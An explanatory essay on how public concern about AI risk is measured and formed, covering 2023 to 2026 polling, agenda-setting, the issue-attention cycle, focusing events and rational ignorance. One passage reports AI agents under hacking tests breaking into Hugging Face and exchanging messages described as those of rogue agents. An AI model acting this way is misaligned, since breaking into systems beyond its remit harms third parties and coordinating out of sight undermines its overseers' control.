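# How public attention to AI safety is formed, and whether information campaigns raise or lower concern

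## What public concern about AI risk is and how it is measured

Public concern about AI risk is how worried people say they are about artificial intelligence (AI), or how likely or serious they think a harm from it would be. These harms range from lost jobs and damaged elections to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Almost all the evidence comes from opinion surveys, most of them American. Headlines about these surveys often confuse concern with what people know about AI, how important they think it is, what policies they want, or their willingness to act.

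Knowledge is what a person can get right, so it is tested with questions that have a correct answer, such as whether Google Translate uses AI. Concern is how worried a person is about AI, which pollsters measure on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, especially when they vote. The polling company Gallup measures it by asking an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and sorting the answers. A policy preference is what someone wants the government to do, and pollsters measure it with questions such as "Do you support stricter regulation of AI?" Action is what people do about an issue, but surveys can only collect their own reports of it, such as whether they have contacted an elected official about AI in the past year. Mobilisation is getting people to act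 on a concern by signing petitions, donating, contacting officials or voting.

A person can score high on one of these and low on the rest. An engineer may know a great deal about AI and not worry about it. A retired teacher may worry and favour strict rules, but still choose whom to vote for based on petrol prices. Someone who had never thought about AI regulation before the interview can still tick "support", because doing so takes no effort.

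The differences matter because public opinion reaches government in several steps. First, something happens, such as AI software breaking into a company's network or a well-known researcher warning of extinction, and journalists may or may not cover it. Campaigners may add an information campaign, an organised effort to change what the public knows or thinks by giving it facts, arguments or warnings. Citizens take in some of this, and it may raise their concern, lower it or leave it unchanged. Higher concern may or may not raise the salience of AI relative to other issues, such as prices and immigration. Politicians have much more reason to act before the election if they expect voters to judge them on AI than if they see a worried public that votes on other issues. Because any of these steps can fail, a poll about worry is weak evidence about votes.

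### Where opinion stood in late 2026

In early October 2026 the polling firm Ipsos questioned 4,506 American adults online for Reuters, including 3,526 registered voters. Reuters reported that 62% of the voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. The share had been roughly the same in August 2025, although in the year between, by Reuters' account, AI agents had hacked into corporate networks and prominent researchers had warned of an existential threat. The news could still have made people who already agreed more certain, which would not show up in a question that counts only agreement. Opinion on a narrower matter did shift over the same months, with the share opposed to the government using AI to choose targets for military strikes rising from 49% to 57%.

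Voters agreed far more widely about the threat to jobs than about loss of control. Of the same voters, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for competition from foreign workers and 60% for illegal immigration. Among Democrats, 80% supported stricter regulation, as did 61% of Republicans.

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research instead asked about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that 64% of adults said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans differed more on speed than on control, with about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans saying development was too fast.

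The Fox News poll of December 2025 measured how worried voters were about AI and how that had changed. Two polling firms, one Democratic and one Republican, interviewed 1,001 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. Of these, 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. The poll's margin of error is 3 points. If the earlier poll's was about the same, the margin on the difference is a little over 4 points, so the rise is unlikely to be noise. Worry rose most among voters under 30 and liberals, by 13 points each. The rise from 2023 to 2025 is compatible with the flat Reuters/Ipsos figure from 2025 to 2026, since the periods barely overlap and the questions measure different things.

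Other autumn polls also show a worried public that wants restraint. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported as its main finding that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it.

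The research firm Russian Field and the science outlet Naked Science surveyed 1,800 Russian adults online between 3 and 6 November 2026, asking whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 59% called the fears justified and 31% called them exaggerated. Among Russians over 60, 68% thought the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. In the AP-NORC poll, by contrast, Americans under 30 were more concerned than those over 60.

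By contrast, AI has low salience, in that few people name it as a top problem. Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults its "most important problem" question by telephone between 1 and 19 July. Government and poor leadership came first with 28%, followed by immigration with 12%, then the economy in general and the cost of living with 11% each. Gallup had no separate category for AI. The nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", rounded to zero, and its highest share since January was 1%, in April. Gallup may have counted some answers from people worried about AI under other categories, such as jobs, but unemployment and jobs together received only 1% in July. Respondents could also name more than one problem, so naming another problem did not prevent them from naming AI.

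Salience may have risen between July and October, but election polling in November gives little sign that it rose very far. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 midterm voters picked the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 picked the state of democracy. CBS News (2026) reported the same two issues at the top of its exit poll, but voters in that poll chose from a list and could not pick an issue that was missing from it.

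AI did become an issue in the 2026 elections, through local opposition to the data centres that run it. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Voters' views of data centres were correlated with their views of AI, which most expected to do more harm than good. But an issue could be a major factor without being a voter's main concern. Roughly nine in ten voters said government corruption was a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. It is also hard to tell how much of the opposition to data centres was about AI rather than noise, water and electricity bills.

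### How the question shapes the answer

The word "could" accounts for part of the gap between alarm and salience. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both honestly agree that AI could get out of control, so agreement shows only that a person has not ruled the danger out. Reporters often read more into it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covers a Politico poll that, by the article's own summary, found that most Americans believe the technology could destroy humanity. People who believe this may be terrified, mildly uneasy or indifferent.

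Asking for a likelihood is more demanding, and the answers then depend heavily on the scale. The best illustration is now three years old. In late spring 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Jamie E and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, tested it on the public for Rethink Priorities, a think tank that paid for the survey itself. They recruited 2,407 usable respondents from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take studies for money. Such a sample is not a random slice of the country, so they modelled how answers varied with age, education, party and other traits, then weighted the predictions by how common each combination of traits is among American adults. They had run a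 similar survey in April. These are the estimates:

| What people answered | Month in 2023 | Estimate for US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they agreed with the statement on extinction risk | June | 59% agreed, 26% disagreed |
| How much they worried about AI in daily life | June | 68% "only a little bit" or less |
| How likely extinction from AI was, on a scale of words | April | 66% "not at all likely" |
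| The chance of extinction from AI by 2100, in percent | June | mean 26%, median 15%, most common answer about 1% |

Without misreporting the data, a campaigner could use the first row and the mean from the last to describe the country as alarmed, and an AI company could use the two middle rows to describe it as calm.

The percentages are the hardest part to interpret. If five people put the chance of extinction at 1%, 1%, 15%, 40% and 73%, the most common answer is 1%, the median (the middle person's answer) is 15% and the mean is 26%, the same three figures as in the survey. A minority with high answers raises the mean without changing the typical person's answer. Jamie E and Moss themselves warned that people who answer in percentages may not grasp what the numbers imply, and advised showing the whole distribution.

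Public opinion probably changed little between the April survey's "not at all likely" and the June survey's median of 15%. Both surveys asked about daily worry, and the share worrying a little or less fell only from 71% to 68%. A random June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a random April respondent, where 50% would mean no difference. The switch from words to numbers is the likelier cause, and an AI Impacts survey also found that answer format affected responses. Smaller wording changes had less effect. When the same people were asked both questions about the 2023 statement, 58% "supported" it and 59% "agreed" with it, though more chose the neutral option when asked about support (18% against 12%).

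Ranking is a stricter test of concern about AI than agreement or likelihood, because it compares AI with other concerns, and the result depends greatly on who does the ranking. Chapman University's annual Survey of American Fears asks people to rate their fear of each item separately, and the researchers then sort the list. The 2026 edition surveyed 1,221 adults between 7 and 21 April, according to *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, an article on the Greek news site Gazzetta. Of these, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process, which ranked third, and 49.7% of AI harming the economy, which ranked seventh. In the same month, Gallup found that 1% named technology as the country's most important problem. To name AI, Gallup's respondents had to think of it unprompted and put it ahead of the government, prices and a war, whereas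 Chapman's respondents did not have to choose between AI and anything else.

The Chapman ranks deserve some scepticism. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that Americans fear AI more than climate change, but this depends on which AI question is used. AI's effects on politics and the economy ranked above climate change, while AI replacing people at work ranked just below it. Only about two points separate third place from seventh, too little to order them with confidence in a sample of this size. AI also entered the top ten "for the first time" in the first year that the survey had questions devoted to it, so its entry is not evidence that fear of AI rose.

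A middle course is to have people rate AI and other concerns on the same scale. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports a survey of 5,062 adults that ended on 4 October. Half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, slightly more than the 48% who were very concerned about people being unable to find work. But 74% were very concerned about petrol and energy prices, 73% about food and consumer goods and 69% about healthcare. AI may therefore be best described as a serious worry for about half the country, behind several worries that more people share.

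Answers also depend on whose risk the question is about. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up 7 points from a year before. The gap is only a rough guide, because Reuters/Ipsos asked voters about AI, while Gallup asked workers about technology.

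Finally, the options offered influence how people answer. Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 chose careful development. AP-NORC offered "about right" as a middle option on speed, and more than a quarter chose it. The Russian question named both "justified" and "exaggerated", which at least made the sceptical answer easy to choose.

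### How a survey experiment works

Comparing polls cannot establish cause and effect. Two polls usually differ in date, sample and wording all at once. If a single poll finds that news readers are more worried than other people, the news may have worried them, or they may read more news because they were already worried. Similarly, in Chapman's data, 46% of weekly AI users feared AI's effect on politics, compared with 55% of people who never use it. Using AI may reduce fear, or less fearful people may be more likely to use it.

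A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning respondents to groups. One group reads, for example, a warning about AI, while a control group reads nothing or something unrelated. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be similar on average in age, politics, news habits and prior worry, as well as in traits that nobody measured. Everyone then answers the same questions, and the difference between the groups' answers estimates the effect of the warning. Researchers can test question wording in the same way, by giving each group a different version of one question.

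Effects usually come in percentage points. If 50% of the control group and 56% of the group that read the warning say they are very worried, the effect is 6 percentage points. (It is also a 12% increase relative to the control group, which sounds bigger and describes the same result.) Chance alone will produce some difference, and for two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ with shares p₁ and p₂, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference is

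1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, so if the measured effect is 6 points, the true effect plausibly lies between 1.6 and 10.4 points. With 200 in each group, the margin is nearly 10 points, and a measured effect of 6 could easily be due to chance. A small experiment may therefore find no effect because it had too few participants to detect one.

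Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the setting is still unrealistic. Researchers show respondents a warning that many would scroll past outside the survey. Respondents usually answer within minutes, before the effect can fade or anyone can argue against the warning. An experiment that asks only how worried people are measures concern. To learn whether a warning also raises salience or leads people to act, researchers have to ask them to rank AI against other issues or give them a petition to sign.

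## How news and events bring AI risk to public notice

Few people have seen an AI system do serious harm, so most of what the public knows about the danger comes from the news. Long before ChatGPT existed, researchers developed three accounts of how an issue comes to public notice. Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. The issue-attention cycle describes how public interest in a problem rises and fades. Research on focusing events concerns why some disasters change which problems governments address while others have little effect.

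### Agenda-setting

Editors decide how many stories an issue gets and how prominently to place them. Readers treat the amount and prominence of coverage as a sign of how much an issue matters, so they rank it higher when coverage increases or becomes more prominent. Their views on what should be done about the issue may not change.

In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw tested whether voters in the 1968 American presidential campaign considered the same issues important that the news emphasised. They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote, to name the key issues regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they measured how much emphasis the newspapers, magazines and television news serving the town gave each issue. The correlation between the emphasis in major stories and the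 importance voters gave the issues was 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match. For minor stories it was 0.979. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the priorities of voters who leaned towards a candidate matched the news as a whole more closely than the news about their own side.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The study divided issue coverage into only five issues, and two of them, foreign policy and law and order, took up most of the coverage. Agreement between voters and journalists on those two alone would produce a high correlation. McCombs and Shaw accepted that a correlation does not prove influence, but they thought it unlikely that editors were following their readers, because none of the nine news outlets came from Chapel Hill. Voters and editors could still both have been reacting to the same events, such as the Vietnam War. The National Association of Broadcasters, a trade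 body with an interest in the result, paid part of the study's cost.

Agenda-setting theory predicts that heavy coverage of AI will make it more prominent in people's minds, whether or not it makes them more concerned. Gallup's "most important problem" question is a good way to test this, but the July 2026 poll ended before most of that year's biggest AI stories. That poll shows only that earlier coverage had not led the public to name technology as a top problem.

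### The issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that American public attention rarely stays on one domestic issue for long, even when the problem is important and remains unsolved. He described five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** A bad condition exists, but hardly anyone notices apart from the people it hurts.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** A striking event alarms the public, which expects society to fix the problem quickly.
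3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would require money and sacrifices from large groups.
4. **Gradual decline of interest.** Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the proposed change and others get bored, often as a newer issue reaches the second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue stays in limbo, and interest flares up now and then.

Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide for the London School of Economics, lists three features of the problems that go through the cycle, since not every problem does. A minority suffers from the problem much more than most people do, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting enough to hold the attention of people who follow the news partly for entertainment.

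Existential risk from AI has the first two features to an unusual degree. Nobody has suffered from it yet, while AI companies and their customers already benefit from AI. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo/YouGov survey of October 2025 in which 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Extinction is dramatic, but warnings about it get less interesting with repetition. The cycle therefore predicts short bursts of attention to AI risk that end with the problem unsolved. Downs also expected attention to stay higher after a burst than it was before.

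*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's cycle against 2,071 creations, replacements and closures of American federal bodies between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. In five areas where the paper compared activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. This supports Downs only indirectly, since a government office can outlive the public interest that created it. The causes of the cycle are less certain than its existence. Nisbet (2006) noted that many studies had observed waves of media attention but few had tested what drives them. Nisbet suggested several possible causes, including competition from other issues, lobbying of the media and journalists' need for a story.

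### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis, disaster, powerful symbol or policymaker's personal experience that draws attention to a neglected problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition so that researchers could measure it. Birkland defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, and affects a definable place or community. Officials and the public also learn of it at almost the same time. He called such events "potential" because nobody can know in advance which will have much effect.

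A focusing event exposes a failure, which draws journalists and officials to the problem. Groups that want change then use the event to promote their solution, while their opponents try to play down the issue. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed the dominant issues in their policy area. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, more cautiously note that many disasters fail to mobilise people and that a single event rarely opens the way to new policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress, but school shootings seldom change policy despite the great attention they attract. Covid-19 dominated the news and the work of Congress, yet it did not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts.

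On this account, an accident with an identifiable victim should draw more public attention to AI risk than an open letter or a book. A letter could still work as a symbol in Kingdon's broader sense.

### The warnings of 2023

A large rise in AI coverage began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, before the warnings about AI risk. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) counted articles on a range of news sites and found that the monthly average rose from 132 in the six months before the release to 842 afterwards. Google searches followed the same pattern. Much of this coverage probably had little to do with danger, so a count of AI stories overstates how much attention AI risk received. In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), coders sorted articles from the Swedish press and found that most made no central argument about risk. Articles about short-term risks increased the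 most, while those about long-term risks increased more modestly.

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most advanced systems. On 29 March *Time* ran an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, calling for a shutdown of AI development. In early May the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers, and on 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Google searches about existential risk from AI rose sharply that spring and had fallen back by late in the year. Because these events fell within eleven weeks, there is no good way to tell how much of the interest came from any one of them.

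Concern changed much less than attention did. Daily worry barely changed between the two Rethink Priorities surveys of 2023, one conducted before Hinton's departure and the extinction statement and the other after. The surveys cannot show whether the pause letter affected worry, because the letter came out before both of them.

The rise and fall in searches fits Downs's account, as does some evidence that AI risk did not return to obscurity. According to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), AI risk was the subject of a small share of *Wall Street Journal* articles before 2016 and has been a persistent topic since. But a business newspaper's coverage of AI risk includes regulation and threats to profits, so these figures are weak evidence about coverage of extinction risk.

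### The book of September 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligent AI could form goals that conflict with human interests and threaten humanity's existence. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The book gave journalists a striking title and a quotable author, and coverage reached the Hindi press. Jansatta's article *Google Trends* mentions the book and reports that Soares had not paid into his retirement fund for ten years, because he thought humanity would probably not last another decade.

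In the same Yahoo/YouGov survey, conducted in the month after the book's publication, 53% of 1,770 American adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. A single survey taken after publication cannot show whether the book changed people's views.

Polls that repeated an earlier question show different trends. When Reuters/Ipsos asked whether AI could get out of control, the result was roughly the same in August 2025, just before the book came out, and in October 2026. Quinnipiac found growing pessimism. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% of adults in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. The share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose 14 points to 70%. The book appeared between the two Quinnipiac polls, but an argument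 about extinction is not an obvious reason for people to worry more about jobs. News of layoffs or people's own experience of AI at work seems at least as plausible an explanation.

### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Of the four cases, this break-in comes closest to Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it was sudden, had an identifiable victim and suggested that worse could follow.

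It fits less well on timing, because the facts came out in stages. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, and reports on how the agents had worked together followed in late August. A gradual release may keep a story in the news for longer, but it also spreads out the shock. The agents' messages to each other may have left a stronger impression than the damage. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian account of a New York Times essay, describes transcripts of rogue agents communicating with each other as the most disturbing episodes of the summer. If the messages did leave the stronger impression, the incident worked partly as a symbol in Kingdon's sense.

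Polling from the autumn is compatible with an effect on fear of AI hacking. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. The hacking figure would be much better evidence of an effect alongside a June result for the same question.

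### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later a senior safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. According to SmarterArticles, outlets including CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios covered this. On 11 September AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) discussed the possibility of extinction and reminded readers of the 2023 statement. The next day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed.

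Searches also rose, but the size of the increase is unclear. Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* reports that Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000% from August to September. It gives no starting figure, so searches could have gone from 20 to 1,020 or from 20,000 to about a million. Searches for "what you need to survive" rose by 1,026%, and searches for water purification tablets by more than 500%. These are weaker signs of interest in AI, since people also want the tablets for hurricanes and camping. The figures for survival searches come from an analysis by Nibble, a learning app that stands to gain from interest in learning. Nibble's own expert, the historian Hannah Platts, suggested that people may find old skills comforting when technology changes fast.

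Even so, the flat Reuters/Ipsos figure shows no rise in concern. This is consistent with agenda-setting, since coverage can bring an issue to mind without changing opinions about it. Reassurance may also have offset the warnings. President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH, and his supporters had reason to listen to him rather than to technology executives. The news may also have reached mainly people who already agreed with it.

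It is too early to say whether attention will last this time. The search figures compare one month with the month before, so they cannot show how quickly interest fell. On Downs's account, September 2026 looks like a period of renewed attention to an issue that has already gone through the cycle once, and journalists had the 2023 statement ready to quote. The essay that Antena 3 relays groups the AI alarm with earlier ones over climate change and Covid, which is some reason to expect that another alarm will eventually replace it.

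### Data centres as a route to AI

Disputes over where to build data centres draw attention to AI among people who may have no interest in superintelligence. A developer proposes a site, and residents hear that it could raise their electricity bills, use local water and make noise. They complain to their council, local journalists cover the argument, and candidates have to take a side. Some residents may then ask what the building is for and whether they want more AI at all. The Los Angeles Times reported that by October data centres had become a prominent issue in major midterm races.

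The local costs of data centres could hold public attention for longer than warnings about extinction. Downs expected interest to fade when most people do not feel the problem themselves, but an electricity bill arrives every month, and each new data centre proposal restarts the argument in another town. DeLeo and colleagues note that opportunities for policy change tend to come from accumulated experience, including that of neighbouring places. Critics of Downs say he ignored how linked issues can raise or suppress attention to each other. Data centres might keep public attention on AI, or they might turn the argument about AI into one about electricity prices.

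Opposition to local AI data centres is broad. In the March poll that Birnbaum describes, 65% of adults opposed one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. By the autumn, nearly three-quarters of voters were opposed, including 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans, according to a Quinnipiac poll reported in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*. Opposition may have grown in between, but the figures are not directly comparable because the first poll covered adults and the second covered voters.

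Local nuisance cannot explain all the opposition to data centres. A poll reported by The Pulse of NH found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new ones anywhere in the country, and still more opposed one in their own community. People who object to distant data centres may be worried about the environment or national energy prices, or they may dislike AI and see the buildings as part of it. CBS News found that voters' views of data centres and of AI were correlated, but this does not show whether data centres put people off AI or the reverse. Surveying the same residents before and after a developer proposes a site would help to answer that question.

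### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

In 2023 several critics argued that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and lost work. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, warned that such talk could divert money and lawmakers' attention. The critics are right that news space and lawmakers' time are limited, but an extinction story could displace a story unrelated to AI, or lead readers to AI's other harms.

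Late that year a researcher in AI governance, who disclosed leaning towards the side worried about extinction, looked for signs of crowding out in Google search data from January 2022 onwards. Because any big AI story raises searches for everything connected with AI, the researcher adjusted for general interest in AI, then estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other subjects. Four were topics, such as algorithmic bias and copyright, and the rest were people and organisations that focus mainly on current harms.

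For ten of the 14, the effect was not distinguishable from zero. The other four effects were small and mixed in direction. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much searches usually vary), searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for AI ethics by 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3, and searches for Emily Bender, a linguist critical of AI hype, rose by 0.4.

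The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, up from $0.57 million over five years in 2021. Several critics also gained followers on X faster during and after the spring of 2023 than before it.

The researcher acknowledged that none of this is strong evidence. The model assumes that only general interest in AI moves searches for existential risk and for other harms together. A Senate hearing that covered both extinction and copyright would violate that assumption. With 14 estimates, chance alone could easily produce one apparent effect. The growth in grants and followers came during an AI boom, so these groups might have gained even more without the talk of extinction. Foundations can also take months to decide on a grant, so some of the money granted in 2023 may reflect earlier priorities.

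News coverage of long-term AI risks does not seem to have crowded out coverage of short-term ones. *Setting the AI Agenda* found that, in the Swedish newspaper articles it examined, stories on both kinds of risk increased after ChatGPT, and those on short-term risks increased more. Public concern about short-term risks does not appear to have been crowded out in 2026 either. In October, after weeks of headlines about extinction, a poll reported by The Pulse of NH found that 65% of Americans saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi also found no distraction effect. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had argued that long-term risks distract from short-term ones, has since publicly said he was wrong.

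## Where people get information about AI risk, and who looks for it

News coverage can draw people's attention to AI, but they still have to decide whether to read past the headline. For most of them, reading further is a poor use of time if their only purpose is to vote well. Anthony Downs made the general argument in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Economists call the result rational ignorance, which means staying uninformed because learning takes more time and effort than it is worth to the person.

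### The single voter's calculation

On Downs's account, a self-interested voter should study an issue before an election only if

p × B > C,

where p is the chance that one vote decides the result, B is what the better result is worth to that voter, and C is the cost of learning enough to tell which result is better.

Some invented but reasonable numbers show how far the cost of becoming informed exceeds the expected benefit to a voter. Suppose the chance of casting the deciding vote in a national election is 1 in 10 million, and the better candidate would leave a voter $10,000 better off. The expected benefit is then a tenth of a cent, while five hours of reading, at $20 an hour, costs $100. To justify the reading, the better result would have to be worth $1 billion to that one voter. In a town election with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a deciding vote, the same $10,000 gives an expected benefit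 of $10, which is still less than the cost of the reading.

Fear of AI barely changes this calculation. If electing the better candidate would cut a voter's chance of dying because of AI by one percentage point, and the voter values their own life at $10 million, B rises to $100,000 and p × B rises to only one cent. So a person can be very afraid of AI and still have no selfish reason to study the candidates' AI policies.

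The argument is much weaker for voters who care about other people. If the better result is worth $1,000 to each of 340 million Americans, the total benefit is $340 billion, and p times that total is $34,000. A voter who gives a stranger's gain 1% of the weight of their own would value reading at about $340, more than the $100 it costs. But that figure is correct only if reading is certain to turn a wrong vote into a right one. If the chance is one in ten, the value falls to $34, which is less than the cost. Whether reading is worthwhile for these voters therefore depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

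### Learning as a by-product

In *The Political Economy of Attention and Electoral Accountability*, Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024) follow Downs in arguing that few people actively search for political information, and that most pick it up while following the news or making a private decision.

People have more reason to research a private decision than a vote, because they control the outcome themselves. A bookkeeper considering a $3,000 training course might read about which accounting tasks AI can already do. If the reading has a one in ten chance of preventing a wasted $3,000, it is worth $300. Parents who wonder what their children should study have a similar reason to read. Both may also form views on AI policy, even though they weren't reading for that purpose.

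This kind of learning covers some AI risks better than others. People make their own choices about work, schooling and electricity bills, but hardly anyone has to make a decision that depends on the chance of human extinction. (Nate Soares, who stopped paying into a retirement fund, is an exception.) This may partly explain why more Americans see AI as a threat to jobs than expect to lose control of it, though job losses are also easier to imagine.

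Balles and colleagues note that some citizens also follow politics because they think they ought to, and that people with extreme preferences have more reason to learn because they see more at stake. Someone who reads out of duty gets satisfaction from doing so, however small the chance that their vote will decide an election.

A German survey from June 2023 suggests that far more people come across information about AI than search for it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews that the polling firm Forsa conducted with 1,506 people aged 14 and over for the federal government's press office. The probabilities in the paper imply that about 80% had recently seen or heard something about AI in the media, about half had discussed it with friends or acquaintances, and only about 28% had searched for information about it.

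### Issue publics

A minority of citizens care strongly about one issue and follow it far more closely than the single voter's calculation would predict. Political scientists call such a group an issue public. Philip Converse described these groups in 1964, using surveys that asked the same Americans the same questions several times over four years. Many people's answers changed between interviews as if they had picked them at random, while a minority gave steady answers. Converse measured how stable opinions were and did not track what anyone read.

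Krosnick (1990), in *Government policy and citizen passion*, defined issue publics by how important people considered their own opinion on an issue. Those who considered it very important tended to think about it often, choose presidential candidates by it and keep the same opinion for years. Most Americans belonged to very few issue publics, and which ones they joined depended on their self-interest, the groups they identified with and their values. But a person can think about an issue such as AI risk every day without looking for new information about it.

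*Selective Exposure to Campaign Communication* (Iyengar, Hahn, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007; published 2008) examined what voters chose to read during an election campaign. About two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, the researchers mailed a CD to 600 registered voters who had computers and internet access at home. It contained George W. Bush's and Al Gore's speeches, advertisements and party platforms, sorted by issue, and software that logged every page the user opened. Usable records came from 220 people, who averaged more than 160 page visits each.

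The researchers used people's circumstances to infer which issue publics they belonged to. For example, they assigned health workers to health care, veterans to veterans' affairs and Catholics to abortion. Members visited pages on their issue between 38% and 80% more often than non-members did. Party preferences were less consistent, as strong Republicans opened more pages about Bush than about Gore, but strong Democrats showed no preference for Gore.

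The percentages make the effect look bigger than it was for some issues. The 80% figure is for Catholics and abortion, but the average participant visited the abortion pages less than once, so 80% more is less than one extra visit. The design may also have exaggerated the role of issues, because users had to choose an issue before choosing a candidate. However, some Catholics do not care much about abortion, and including them probably made the measured difference smaller than the true one.

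Holbrook and colleagues (2005) tested the idea more directly in laboratory experiments, which Iyengar and colleagues summarise. Participants tended to choose information on the issues they rated as important to them, and later remembered more about those issues. When the researchers showed everyone the information on every issue, the difference in memory disappeared. This suggests that people who care about an issue know more about it because they choose to read about it, not because they remember it better.

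The issue public for AI, meaning the people who care strongly about it, was probably small in 2026, judging by how few people named technology as the country's top problem. But someone can care strongly about AI and still think another problem is worse. This group may include enthusiasts as well as people who are worried, since a software engineer whose income depends on AI has as much reason to follow the subject as someone who fears extinction.

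### Where people hear about AI and whom they trust

What people outside the issue public learn about AI depends largely on the sources they already use. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an online survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted to match the population. The Future of Life Institute, which published the results, campaigns to steer AI away from large-scale risks and organised the 2023 pause letter. It therefore benefits from evidence that people are worried and that they trust experts outside the AI companies.

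Survey respondents' top sources of information about AI were social media, traditional news media and science communicators. The sources they most often said they trusted for guidance on AI safety included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. Few people get their information directly from the university researchers they trust, so researchers' warnings usually reach them through news stories or other people's posts.

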